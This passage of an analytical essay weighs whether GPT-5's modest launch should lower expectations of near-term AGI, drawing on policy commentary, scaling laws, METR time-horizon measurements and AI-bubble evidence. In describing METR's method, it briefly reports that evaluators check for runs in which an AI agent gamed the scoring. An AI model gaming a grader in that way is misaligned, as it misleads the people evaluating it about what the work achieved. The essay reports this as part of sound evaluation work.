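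The day Schmidt and Xu's article appeared, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared it with Schmidt's Wall Street Journal piece from a few months earlier in *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Farrell, 2025). In the earlier piece, Schmidt expected AI to reach the level of the world's top scientists "likely by the end of the decade". Schmidt and Xu now wrote that the timing of AGI was uncertain and that "science has yet to find a clear path" to intelligence surpassing that of humans. They gave no new date, but they were clearly less confident. They worried that the fixation on AGI was alienating the public and distracting companies from technology that already worked, while China was putting that technology to use.

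Schmidt's policy views had changed less. In March, Fortune (2025) reported on a paper in which he and his co-authors warned against treating AI as an all-or-nothing battle for dominance. They expected AI to be so powerful that rival states would need a form of deterrence, modeled on nuclear deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. So he opposed an all-out race both when he thought AGI was near and when he was unsure. Given the article's date, GPT-5 may have helped make him less sure of his forecast, but it cannot explain a view he held five months earlier.

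Farrell saw the article as a sign that a whole worldview was breaking down. In January he had described a "New Washington Consensus", which he thought Schmidt had done more than anyone to shape. It took the familiar beliefs that AGI was close and that the first to reach it would probably win, and added that competition with China mattered above all and that America's great advantage was its control of advanced chips. He counted Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among its believers. He thought the strategy depended on self-improving AI. Chip controls cost American firms sales in China and damaged relations with Beijing, but those losses would look trivial if the United States got an AI that could keep improving itself. Much of this reasoning failed if AGI was far off.

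Farrell drew on his own conversations in Washington and a Wired article based on interviews with former Biden officials, several of whom confirmed that AGI had figured in the chip decisions. These sources are reasonably good support for his account of how the consensus formed, but his evidence that it was breaking up in August is weaker. It consists of Schmidt's change of mind, the Wired article's criticism of the chip strategy, and a Foreign Affairs essay that Farrell had co-written. In January, he had already doubted that AGI was near. He never mentions GPT-5, and he gives causes that have nothing to do with AI progress, such as China's hold over rare earth minerals, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio had complained about in June.

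These writers still shared one part of the consensus, the expectation that the AI race with China would have a winner. Schmidt and Xu argued against chasing AGI on the grounds that America might fall behind China. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to treat the race as "a marathon, not a sprint". All four redefined it as a contest to make the most use of ordinary machines rather than to build the smartest one.

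### If GPT-5 had impressed everyone

If GPT-5's launch had gone brilliantly, Horowitz and Kahn would have lost their best recent example and the opening of their article, which begins with Altman's Death Star post. A large enough leap would also have made their expectation of gradual progress harder to defend. The scholars' other arguments, about disputed definitions of AGI, the history of electricity, failed AI pilot projects and China's adoption plans, would still have stood.

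The timing supports this, since other people made nearly all of these points before August 7. In May, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI is not a clear, actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion, according to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary of their essay. On July 21, Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) urged the United States to act like "a strategic marathoner" and predicted that the country with the best models would not necessarily gain the most. Nine days later, The Center Square published *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), which has a title similar to Schmidt and Xu's later one and praises the White House's AI Action Plan for not using the term.

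Horowitz and Kahn had been making a related case since June. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argued that comparing AI to nuclear weapons inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Webster's article, published six days before GPT-5 came out, divides the field into three camps. "Sprinters" expect AGI imminently, "marathoners" expect AI to spread unevenly from sector to sector, and "skeptics" think AGI is decades away if it comes at all. He judged that marathoners already dominated among experts in both the United States and China. He took no poll, so this is one well-placed observer's impression, but it still makes it hard to argue that GPT-5 changed the experts' minds.

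GPT-5 probably helped the scholars most in reaching readers. An abstract warning about hype is easier to remember when it comes with a famous executive, a picture of the Death Star and a product that people had tried and disliked. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) brought Horowitz and Kahn's conclusion to a general audience within days, which could make the conclusion more influential without adding any evidence for it.

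### Adopting AI while preparing for AGI

Horowitz and Kahn largely agree that a government can spread today's AI and prepare for AGI at the same time. They write that none of their proposals means officials should "abandon thinking about AGI", and they note that support for research, chip manufacturing and electricity would also bring more advanced systems closer. But they say the pursuit of AGI must not come at the expense of adoption.

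The two goals conflict in places. Webster writes that a true sprint might require scaling back or even canceling a new fighter jet or attack submarine to pay for AI. Sprinters would build huge data centers for training models, while marathoners would build smaller ones near users. Sprinters would also hoard advanced chips and keep them from China. A government should not make such expensive choices on a hunch, and planning is much cheaper. By Webster's figures, the federal government spent $3.3 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, about 3 percent of the $109 billion that American companies invested in 2024. A few offices that track AI progress and write contingency plans would hardly slow the adoption of chatbots in federal agencies.

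Defense ministries routinely plan for wars they consider unlikely, and a modest chance of AGI may justify planning too. But this reasoning supports cheap precautions better than crash programs, and without a believable estimate of the odds it could justify preparing for almost anything. Lindsay would reply that his estimate is close to zero. Officials who based policy on that estimate would have to be nearly certain that he is right about the nature of judgment, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

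More moderate skeptics tend to favor some preparation. A writer for Brookings, another think tank, denies that companies are close to building a threatening AI, but thinks developers who want to build general intelligence must eventually face the risks. In Lawfare, a critic of "AGI by 2027" claims argues that even a decade's delay would change what governments should do. That seems right, because with ten more years, Washington could put adoption first and fund slower safety work, and it would have little reason for an emergency program.

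States also have a reason to plan even if AGI is impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection that Horowitz co-edited, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even when they are wrong. A government that feared its rival was about to build a decisive AI might therefore attack the rival's data centers. Kreps and colleagues set out ways to lower that risk that even a committed AGI skeptic could support: states could harden and hide their facilities, threaten retaliation, or offer reassurance such as greater transparency.

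In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, whom Farrell had listed among the believers in the old consensus, gave the most systematic reply. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026) ask three questions rather than predict AI's future: whether progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long while, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds, and they work out what the United States should do in each.

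A new Manhattan Project might make sense if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing for it. If China is not racing, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States would not need such a mobilization and could slow down to let safety catch up. Horowitz and Kahn's advice against a sprint could therefore be sound even if AGI is coming. Investments in computing power, energy, basic research, manufacturing and alliances are useful in most of the eight worlds.

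The scheme gives no estimate of how likely each world is, and officials need at least a rough one to divide a budget. It does show how little they could learn from GPT-5. A disappointing American model is evidence only about whether AI progress is leveling off, not about how easily China could copy a better one or what Beijing intends. Even for judging whether progress is leveling off, the size of the improvement matters far more than how people felt about the launch.

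## What the measurements say about GPT-5 and slowing returns

GPT-5 was a small improvement on o3 and a very large one on the original GPT-4, and it was close to the trend of earlier years. People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about whether progress was slowing, because "slowing" can mean at least three things.

Some people who talk about slowing returns mean that each new release brings a smaller gain than the last. A company can cause that by releasing models more often, because each model then has less time to improve on the previous one. Others mean that gains per year are shrinking, which matters most for AGI forecasts because they include dates. Researchers often mean that each added unit of computing power brings less improvement, which was also true in the years when AI improved fastest.

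### Why more computing power buys less

Developers train a language model by adjusting it until it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. They measure its remaining error with a number called the loss, which falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. Researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University popularized such curves, known as scaling laws, in 2020. A common form is:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

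C is the amount of computation used in training, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that amount. L∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted. The remainder, aC^(−b), is the reducible error. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows. Researchers estimate L∞, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results.

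If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11%. A hundred times the computing power cuts it by about 21%. Halving it takes roughly a million times as much computing power.

Returns per dollar fall even faster than those percentages suggest. Suppose a $1 million training run leaves a reducible error of 1. Raising the budget to $10 million lowers the error by 0.109, and raising it to $100 million lowers it by another 0.097. The second increase costs $90 million instead of $9 million and lowers the error slightly less, so each added dollar buys about one-eleventh as much improvement. The formula predicts this decline even when scaling works. A loss that stayed above the predicted curve as computing power grew would be evidence that scaling had failed.

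The formula does not determine how fast AI becomes more useful, partly because budgets have grown so quickly. The research group Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), estimates that the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. If b is 0.05, that growth would cut the reducible error by nearly 8% a year, even though each dollar bought less improvement than the one before. The pace would slow only when companies ran short of money, chips or electricity.

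Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a useless assistant into a good one. But the loss curve doesn't show how reliable each step is, and a lower loss might equally come from better guesses about text that no customer cares about. Useful abilities could grow quickly or slowly under the same scaling law.

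### Whether GPT-5 tested scaling

Gary Marcus wrote in a New York Times essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He had explained why on his blog two days after the launch. People saw GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances over their predecessors, he argued, but GPT-5 was "barely better than last month's flavor of the month", which was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. He thought the other companies that had tried to build a model worthy of the name GPT-5 had all run into the same problems. He concluded that after half a trillion dollars of investment in the idea that scaling alone might produce AGI, it was time to try something else.

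Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, replied that Marcus had never told his readers that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Testing whether much more computing power still improves models requires training one with much more computing power. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had used around 100 times as much training computation for each whole-numbered GPT as for the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 arithmetic operations for GPT-5's pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch AI gives no exact figure for GPT-5 but thinks it very likely used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which came out less than six months earlier.

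Marcus answered on X that GPT-5 was at least as big as GPT-4.5 and "surely scaled up" compared with GPT-4, the model he had been comparing it with. Epoch AI's estimate counts against the first claim. The second may well be true, but it does little to support his argument. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. If GPT-5 used three times as much, a scaling law with b at 0.05 would predict a cut of only about 5% in the reducible error, so a small gain from size alone would be consistent with the law.

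His better argument was that if OpenAI chose not to scale up, that was "even more reason" to think the company knew scaling had reached diminishing returns. He asked why a company valued at $300 billion, whose whole plan was to scale, had not done it.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had found a better use for its computing power. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage in which they teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could produce an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.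 OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and its rivals were catching up.

So Marcus was right that making models bigger had become a less attractive way to improve them. Mowshowitz concedes that it had "lost steam" in relative terms, but says this was already clear from o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. This does not establish a general slowdown, because companies can move money to a better method even when making models bigger still works well.

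GPT-4.5 is a fairer test of scaling than GPT-5, because OpenAI used about ten times as much computation to pre-train it as it used for GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow checked whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as expected from the extra computation. Meta had released eight Llama 3 text models of very different sizes within eight months, so training methods probably changed little between them. Their results give a rough curve of benchmark performance against pre-training computation, and GPT-4.5 fell on or slightly above it.

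This is decent evidence that pre-training still worked, though the curve comes from another company's models. GPT-4.5 also arrived two years after GPT-4, and any improvement in training methods over that time would have made the result look better. The model was on the curve but was still not a success. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst whom Transformer interviewed, believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic and saw this as "a big disaster".

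Epoch AI thought that post-training could not keep growing at its recent pace for much more than a year. Scaling it up was cheap in 2024 and 2025 because it started so small, but one estimate has developers multiplying it by ten every four months. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, tripling it will cost nearly as much as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to need a bigger training run than GPT-4.5. The figures for GPT-5 also cover only its final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 was probably more expensive to develop than GPT-4.5 even though it was cheaper to train. Counting all research spending might show that returns had fallen.

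### How much better GPT-5 was

The best-known measure of AI progress over several years comes from METR, an independent organization that tests frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI runs.

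METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and its staff look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as:

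P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR put GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just over one hour to nearly five. Its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

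Kwa and colleagues had found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019. METR first estimated the horizon of o3, which came out 113 days before GPT-5, at 94 minutes. At that rate of doubling, the horizon would reach about 140 minutes by GPT-5's release on August 7, and METR measured 138 minutes for GPT-5. The confidence intervals are wide, so the match is partly luck, but it shows little sign of a slowdown.

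In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates using a larger set of tasks, with more than twice as many that take people at least eight hours. GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes, and GPT-4's fell from about five minutes to three and a half. GPT-5 was still roughly in line with the trend since 2023, in which horizons doubled about every 131 days on the new tasks. It was slightly below the faster trend since 2024, in which they doubled every 89 days. Starting from o3, that faster rate would have led to a horizon of nearly five hours, which is still within GPT-5's confidence interval. The pattern is more reliable than the exact minutes, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and in March it corrected a mistake that affected its measurements.

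Using METR's original figures, Epoch AI found that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The gain per release shrank, but the second gain also took less time, about 29 months compared with 34. The horizon doubled roughly every six and a half months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI also compared the two leaps on benchmarks that people cared about at the time, and found dramatic gains in both. This evidence is weaker because Epoch deliberately picked tests on which the earlier model had struggled, and had to use different tests for each leap since newer models had nearly maxed out the old ones. On a few tests, it could not find scores for the original GPT-4 and used a later version, which probably makes GPT-5's improvement look smaller than it was.

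A separate measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into a single score. The table sets it beside METR's time horizons.

| Model | Release | Epoch AI's index | METR's first estimate | METR's January 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
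| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 109 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

GPT-5 beat o3 by only 3.2 points on the index, and Grok 4 by even less, so Marcus had reason to call it incremental. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 outperformed OpenAI's earlier models on most published benchmarks but led competitors on only some. The forecaster Peter Wildeford found that the testers he trusted were unexcited. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no real improvement in mathematical work.

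But GPT-5's 3.2-point lead over o3 came in less than four months, a rate of about 10 points a year. Its 24-point lead over GPT-4 came in 29 months, which is about the same rate. The o3 score is uncertain by a few points either way, so the four-month rate is only a rough guide.

By the end of 2025, Epoch AI had found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. It dates the acceleration to April 2024, and a similar but smaller one in METR's data to October 2024. Reasoning models became important at around the same time. Both measures are evidence against any claim in August 2025 that AI was improving more slowly each year.

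### Code that passes tests and code that people can use

A weakness of both measures is that they depend heavily on tasks that a computer can grade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many of METR's tasks are unrealistic, that computers score them automatically, and that the horizons are far shorter if the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

On August 12, five days after GPT-5 came out, METR published a *Research Update* (2025) on the scoring problem. It describes a small experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from that February. The researchers chose 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. These tasks had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The researchers gave the model each task without showing it the programmers' tests, then ran those tests on its code.

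The model's code passed all of the tests 38% of the time, about what METR would have expected from the model's time horizon of roughly an hour. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that a project could accept none of them without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed every test. The most common problems with those four were that the model had not written adequate tests of its own or had left out documentation. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to fix each of them, about a third of the time it took to do a task from scratch.

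This is good evidence that a time horizon overstates how much finished work an AI can deliver. It helps explain how a model could do well on benchmarks while its users remained unimpressed. But 18 tasks is a small sample, the two projects have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic setup that may have limited the model's performance. The researchers also judged the code themselves instead of asking the projects' maintainers.

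The gap between passing tests and producing usable work suggests slowing only if it was growing. If usable work always needs, say, a horizon four times as long, then it arrives 14 months later on a seven-month doubling time but improves just as fast. METR saw partial progress on documentation and code quality, and thought these might be improving at a similar pace. It also thought the gap could widen, because developers increasingly train models on tasks that computers can grade, which may make the models better at passing tests without improving the rest of their work as much. One experiment on one model cannot show whether the gap was growing. A skeptic in August 2025 could reasonably have argued that benchmarks exaggerated progress, but would have needed evidence from several models over time to argue that progress was slowing.

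### Marcus's argument about unfamiliar problems

Marcus's deepest objection to models like GPT-5 applies to them at any size. He argues that neural networks handle problems like those in their training data but fail when the problems change, a difficulty researchers call distribution shift. He had demonstrated it in the much simpler networks of 1998. In August 2025 he pointed to a new paper from Arizona State University, which found that step-by-step reasoning in language models was "a brittle mirage" outside their training. He thought this weakness explained why every company's models kept making the same kinds of mistakes, and he recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world.

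The Arizona State researchers relied mainly on small models trained from scratch. This let them control exactly what the models had seen but made it harder to apply their result to a frontier model. Marcus's examples from GPT-5 itself included illegal chess moves and confusion about the parts of objects in pictures. Mowshowitz complains that critics often search for a question the model gets wrong and then write as if it always fails. Litt, who had been unimpressed with GPT-5's mathematics, still thought the Times essay would mislead readers about what such models could do.

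A fairer way to test the argument is to give a model many problems that it has never seen. François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks try to do this with colored-grid puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 9.9% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, and Grok 4 scored about 16%. Marcus cited GPT-5's score, and it was some of his best evidence, because the newest flagship model had done poorly on unfamiliar problems and was behind a competitor.

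That evidence did not last. On December 4, 2026, the organizers announced a winning score of 91.25% in their annual contest, up from 24.03% the year before (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, achieved this score on hidden puzzles. The comparison with GPT-5 is inexact because contestants build systems specially for these puzzles, while GPT-5 was a general product.

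The design of such systems partly supports Marcus's view. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It uses a freely available language model, shrunk to run on four modest chips. Several copies of the model write and test small programs that transform the grids, and another step inspects and revises the answers. Because programs are made of explicit symbols, Marcus could fairly say that the system combines the two approaches as he advised. But the language model writes the programs, so such models seem able to help overcome distribution shift. The low scores of August 2025 were accurate for the models of that month but a poor basis for a forecast.

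### How far GPT-5 should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives a way to work out how much one disappointing model should matter. All the probabilities in the following example are illustrative. Suppose an official believed before the launch that there was a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. Suppose also that a modest GPT-5 had a probability of 0.6 if AGI was coming by then, and 0.9 if it was not. After seeing a modest GPT-5, the official should believe:

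P(AGI by 2030 | modest GPT-5) = (0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.81 ≈ 0.22

The estimate falls from 30% to about 22%. Refusing to lower it at all would mean ignoring evidence, but a drop of this size is hardly a reason to abandon a plan that made sense the day before. The drop is small because, on these numbers, the official already thought there was an 81% chance that GPT-5 would be modest. A spectacular GPT-5 would have been more surprising and would have raised the estimate to about 63%.

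Most of the disagreement is about the 0.6. Someone who believed that AGI by 2030 required a giant leap in August 2025 might have put it at 0.2, and should then have cut their estimate to about 9%. Someone who had followed GPT-4.5 and o3 closely, and so already expected a modest GPT-5, might have put it at 0.8 and should have moved only to about 28%. People who had believed the hype therefore had the most reason to change their minds, but their change of mind was a poor guide for anyone who had discounted the hype from the start.

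Krishnan's claim that imminent AGI had been proved wrong needs much stronger assumptions. For a modest GPT-5 to lower the estimated chance of near-term AGI from 30% to 1%, it would have to be about 42 times as likely if AGI was not near than if it was. If "near" means within several years, almost every way of reaching AGI in that time would have to include an amazing GPT-5, which hardly anyone had argued.

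An official who revised their estimate because of GPT-5 should also have revised it for AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely AI was to achieve this by 2025. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, specialists gave it 8.6% and superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, gave it 2.3%. If the medal was twice as likely in a world with AGI by 2030 as in one without (again an invented figure), it would raise the official's estimate from 22% to about 36%. A medal in mathematics may not be that informative about AGI, but the official would need a reason to count GPT-5's disappointing results as evidence and ignore the surprising medal.

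A larger shift toward skepticism would require evidence that would be unlikely if AGI were near. One example is a model trained with 100 times the computing power of its predecessor that was barely better. If such a result had a probability of 0.1 given AGI by 2030 and 0.5 otherwise, seeing it would cut a 30% estimate of AGI by 2030 to about 8%. Another example is a year in which METR's time horizon stayed flat for every leading company, since the trend of doubling every seven months implies that it should more than triple. More articles about GPT-5's launch would add little evidence, since they would all describe the same model.

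## Whether an AI investment bubble counts against near-term AGI

An AI bubble means investors have paid more for AI companies and data centers than future profits will justify. People were warning of one before GPT-5 came out. In July 2025, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than the top ten were at the height of the dot-com boom. Talk of a bubble made headlines in the weeks after the launch, and some writers treated the bubble and GPT-5 as two signs of the same failure.

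### How bubble talk took hold in August 2025

Altman helped start the talk of an AI bubble at his dinner with reporters on August 14. He said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and compared their mood to the dot-com boom. Edwards (2025) counted three uses of the word "bubble" in 15 seconds, after which Altman urged the reporters not to write a story about it. He still had faith in the technology, and TMTPost's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Warns of AI Bubble Amid Soaring Industry Investment* (2025) quotes him calling AI "the most important thing to happen in a very long time".

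A few days later, news spread of a study under MIT's name reporting that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. On August 19, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 1.4%. Nvidia lost 3.5% and the software company Palantir 9.4%, according to Fortune's *Just don't call it an AI bubble* (2025). Shares were falling again the next morning, and AP's *Nvidia, Palantir and Other AI Stars Keep Falling Sharply* (2025) suggested the MIT study as a possible cause.

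In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Jeremy Kahn (2025) thought that traders were looking for reasons to sell. He pointed out that Altman had been talking about privately held startups, which most of those traders did not own.

The August 19 scare in tech stocks was small. Fortune's *Tech stocks head south* (2025) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of the Nasdaq's biggest companies, ended August down just 0.16%. GPT-5 was probably not what worried investors that day, because the S&P 500 had set a record in the week after the model's release, when they had already seen it and read the complaints.

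### What the 95% figure measured

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) worked on *The GenAI Divide* with NANDA, a project that grew out of MIT's Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

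The widely cited figure covers only AI tools built for a particular task. About 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. But about 40% reported success with general chatbots. At more than 90% of the companies surveyed, workers regularly used their own AI tools on the job.

The researchers defined success in two ways. In the main text, a tool succeeded if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it had to get past the pilot stage and have measurable performance targets, and the researchers measured its returns six months after the pilot, a period they concede may be too short. A tool that only broke even, or that paid off in its second year, could easily have counted as a failure. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes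 Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who objected that "unsuccessful" in this sense does not mean "zero returns", which is how the study's summary describes the result.

The headlines also got the arithmetic wrong. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, notes that 80% of the organizations had never piloted a custom tool, so they shouldn't count as failures. A quarter of those that did run a pilot succeeded. But if the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin believes, that means about three successes in ten pilots. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Wiblin's 25% describes the study's results better than the headline did, but it is not much more reliable as an estimate for American businesses in general.

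The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. They concluded that companies need AI agents that remember and adapt, and they named NANDA's own technology as part of the answer. Jeremy Kahn saw no sign that they had skewed the results, and he noted that earlier surveys had found similar failure rates without hurting share prices. Romero (2025) recounts in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* that an October 2025 Wharton report found 75% of companies already seeing positive returns. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a company can profit from its staff using chatbots even if it has no custom tool that has changed its accounts.

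The study has some bearing on AGI because of its explanation for the 95% figure, rather than the figure itself. Challapally and colleagues blame a "learning gap", by which they mostly mean that the tools did not learn, though Jeremy Kahn takes the phrase to mean that companies had not learned to use them. A lawyer told the researchers that ChatGPT was excellent for first drafts but kept repeating the same mistakes and forgot what her clients preferred. An AI that cannot learn on the job falls well short of a human colleague, and Horowitz and Lauren Kahn listed the same weakness in Foreign Affairs. The lawyer's complaint is fair evidence about the products of early 2025, but not about how long the problem would take to fix.

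### What the Bank of England and the IMF warned of

In October, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, gave a more careful warning. It judged that the risk of a "sharp market correction" had increased. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), American share prices were close to their dot-com peak relative to companies' past profits, but still below it relative to expected profits. The five largest companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500, the highest share in 50 years.

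The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also saw parallels with the late 1990s. In *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025), IMF chief economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas warned that high profit expectations might go unmet, "as often happens when new general-purpose technologies are introduced". But he did not think a crash would necessarily spread. Michael West Media's *AI investment boom could lead to bust, IMF warns* reports that AI investment had grown by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% in the dot-com years, and that Gourinchas saw few links through debt. By January, the IMF was more worried. Its *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) says that the US stock market was worth 226% of annual US output, up from 132% in 2001, and that many important AI companies were borrowing without being publicly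 listed.

These officials were judging financial risk, and their warnings could prove right even if AI does not disappoint. The Bank's committee said that slow progress in AI could bring prices down, but so could stronger competition or "conceptual breakthroughs" that would let developers build powerful AI with fewer data centers. Such a breakthrough would hurt investors while bringing AGI closer.

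### From share prices to AGI

The bubble argument against near-term AGI is that AI asset prices assume AGI is coming soon, those prices are too high, and therefore AGI is not coming soon. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* makes this argument most directly, saying that a crash would be "a strong signal" that optimism about AI had been misplaced. It was posted in late 2025 on a forum for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members expect AGI soon.

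In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, the economist Servaas Storm reasons mainly in the other direction. He starts from GPT-5, which he calls "a dud", and the 95% figure, and concludes that scaling will not lead to AGI and that the bubble is about to burst. The argument is coherent, but because the bubble is its conclusion, citing the bubble as a further reason to doubt AGI counts the GPT-5 evidence twice.

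Investors were probably not pricing in AGI in the first place. One commenter on the forum post reports reading every analyst report they could find without seeing AGI treated as a serious prospect. The analysts expected better office software, online shopping and customer service. Storm himself cites an S&P Global forecast that generative AI would earn $85 billion in 2029. A few large technology companies were spending nearly $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, so the forecast is good evidence that they were overspending. But $85 billion is also far too low for a forecast based on machines that can do most human work.

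AI stock prices were high but not extraordinary. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) found that investors were paying about 31 times the next year's expected profits for a typical AI stock, compared with 19 times for a typical company in the S&P 500. If an AI company's profits grew 10% a year faster than other companies' profits, that gap would close in about five years. Successful technology companies have grown that fast without building AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most committed to AGI, were not publicly traded, so stock prices reflected hopes for them only indirectly.

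The staff do give one reason to think that AGI mattered to investors. They write that spending on data centers rested on the expectations that many people would use AI and that developers would need enormous computing power to build very powerful models. The second expectation is close to a bet on AGI, so the premise is partly true, though more so for data center spending than for share prices.

Nobody could know at the time whether prices were too high. Economists at the Bank of Italy found that the valuations would be justifiable if profits grew as fast as analysts predicted.

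Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because investors can make mistakes about things other than the date of AGI. A share's price can be written as:

Price = pA + (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability that investors give to AGI arriving soon, A is what a share would be worth if it does, and B is what the share would be worth if it doesn't. If p is 20%, A is $300 and B is $50, investors will pay 0.2 × $300 + 0.8 × $50, or $100. If the share is really worth $70, investors may have overestimated the probability of AGI arriving soon, which should have been 8%. But they may have been right about the probability and overestimated either what the share would be worth with AGI, which should have been $150, or what it would be worth without AGI, which should have been $12.50. Each of these three corrections gives $70, but only the first concerns when AGI will arrive.

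The forum discussion contains a better version of the argument, which does not depend on investors having priced in AGI. It argues by analogy with chess. If computers had been unable to play chess, that would have been strong evidence against imminent AGI, even though IBM's Deep Blue playing it well in 1996 was not strong evidence in favor. Similarly, if AI could not earn enough to justify prices based on better spreadsheets and customer service, AGI would have to be a long way off.

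This comparison holds if prices fall because AI cannot do those ordinary jobs. It doesn't hold if AI can do them but brings in little revenue, because the AI is then like a computer that plays chess well but makes little money.

### Four ways that prices and AGI can combine

High or fair prices can each go with near or distant AGI, and none of the four combinations is far-fetched.

| | AI is overpriced | AI is fairly priced |
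|---|---|---|
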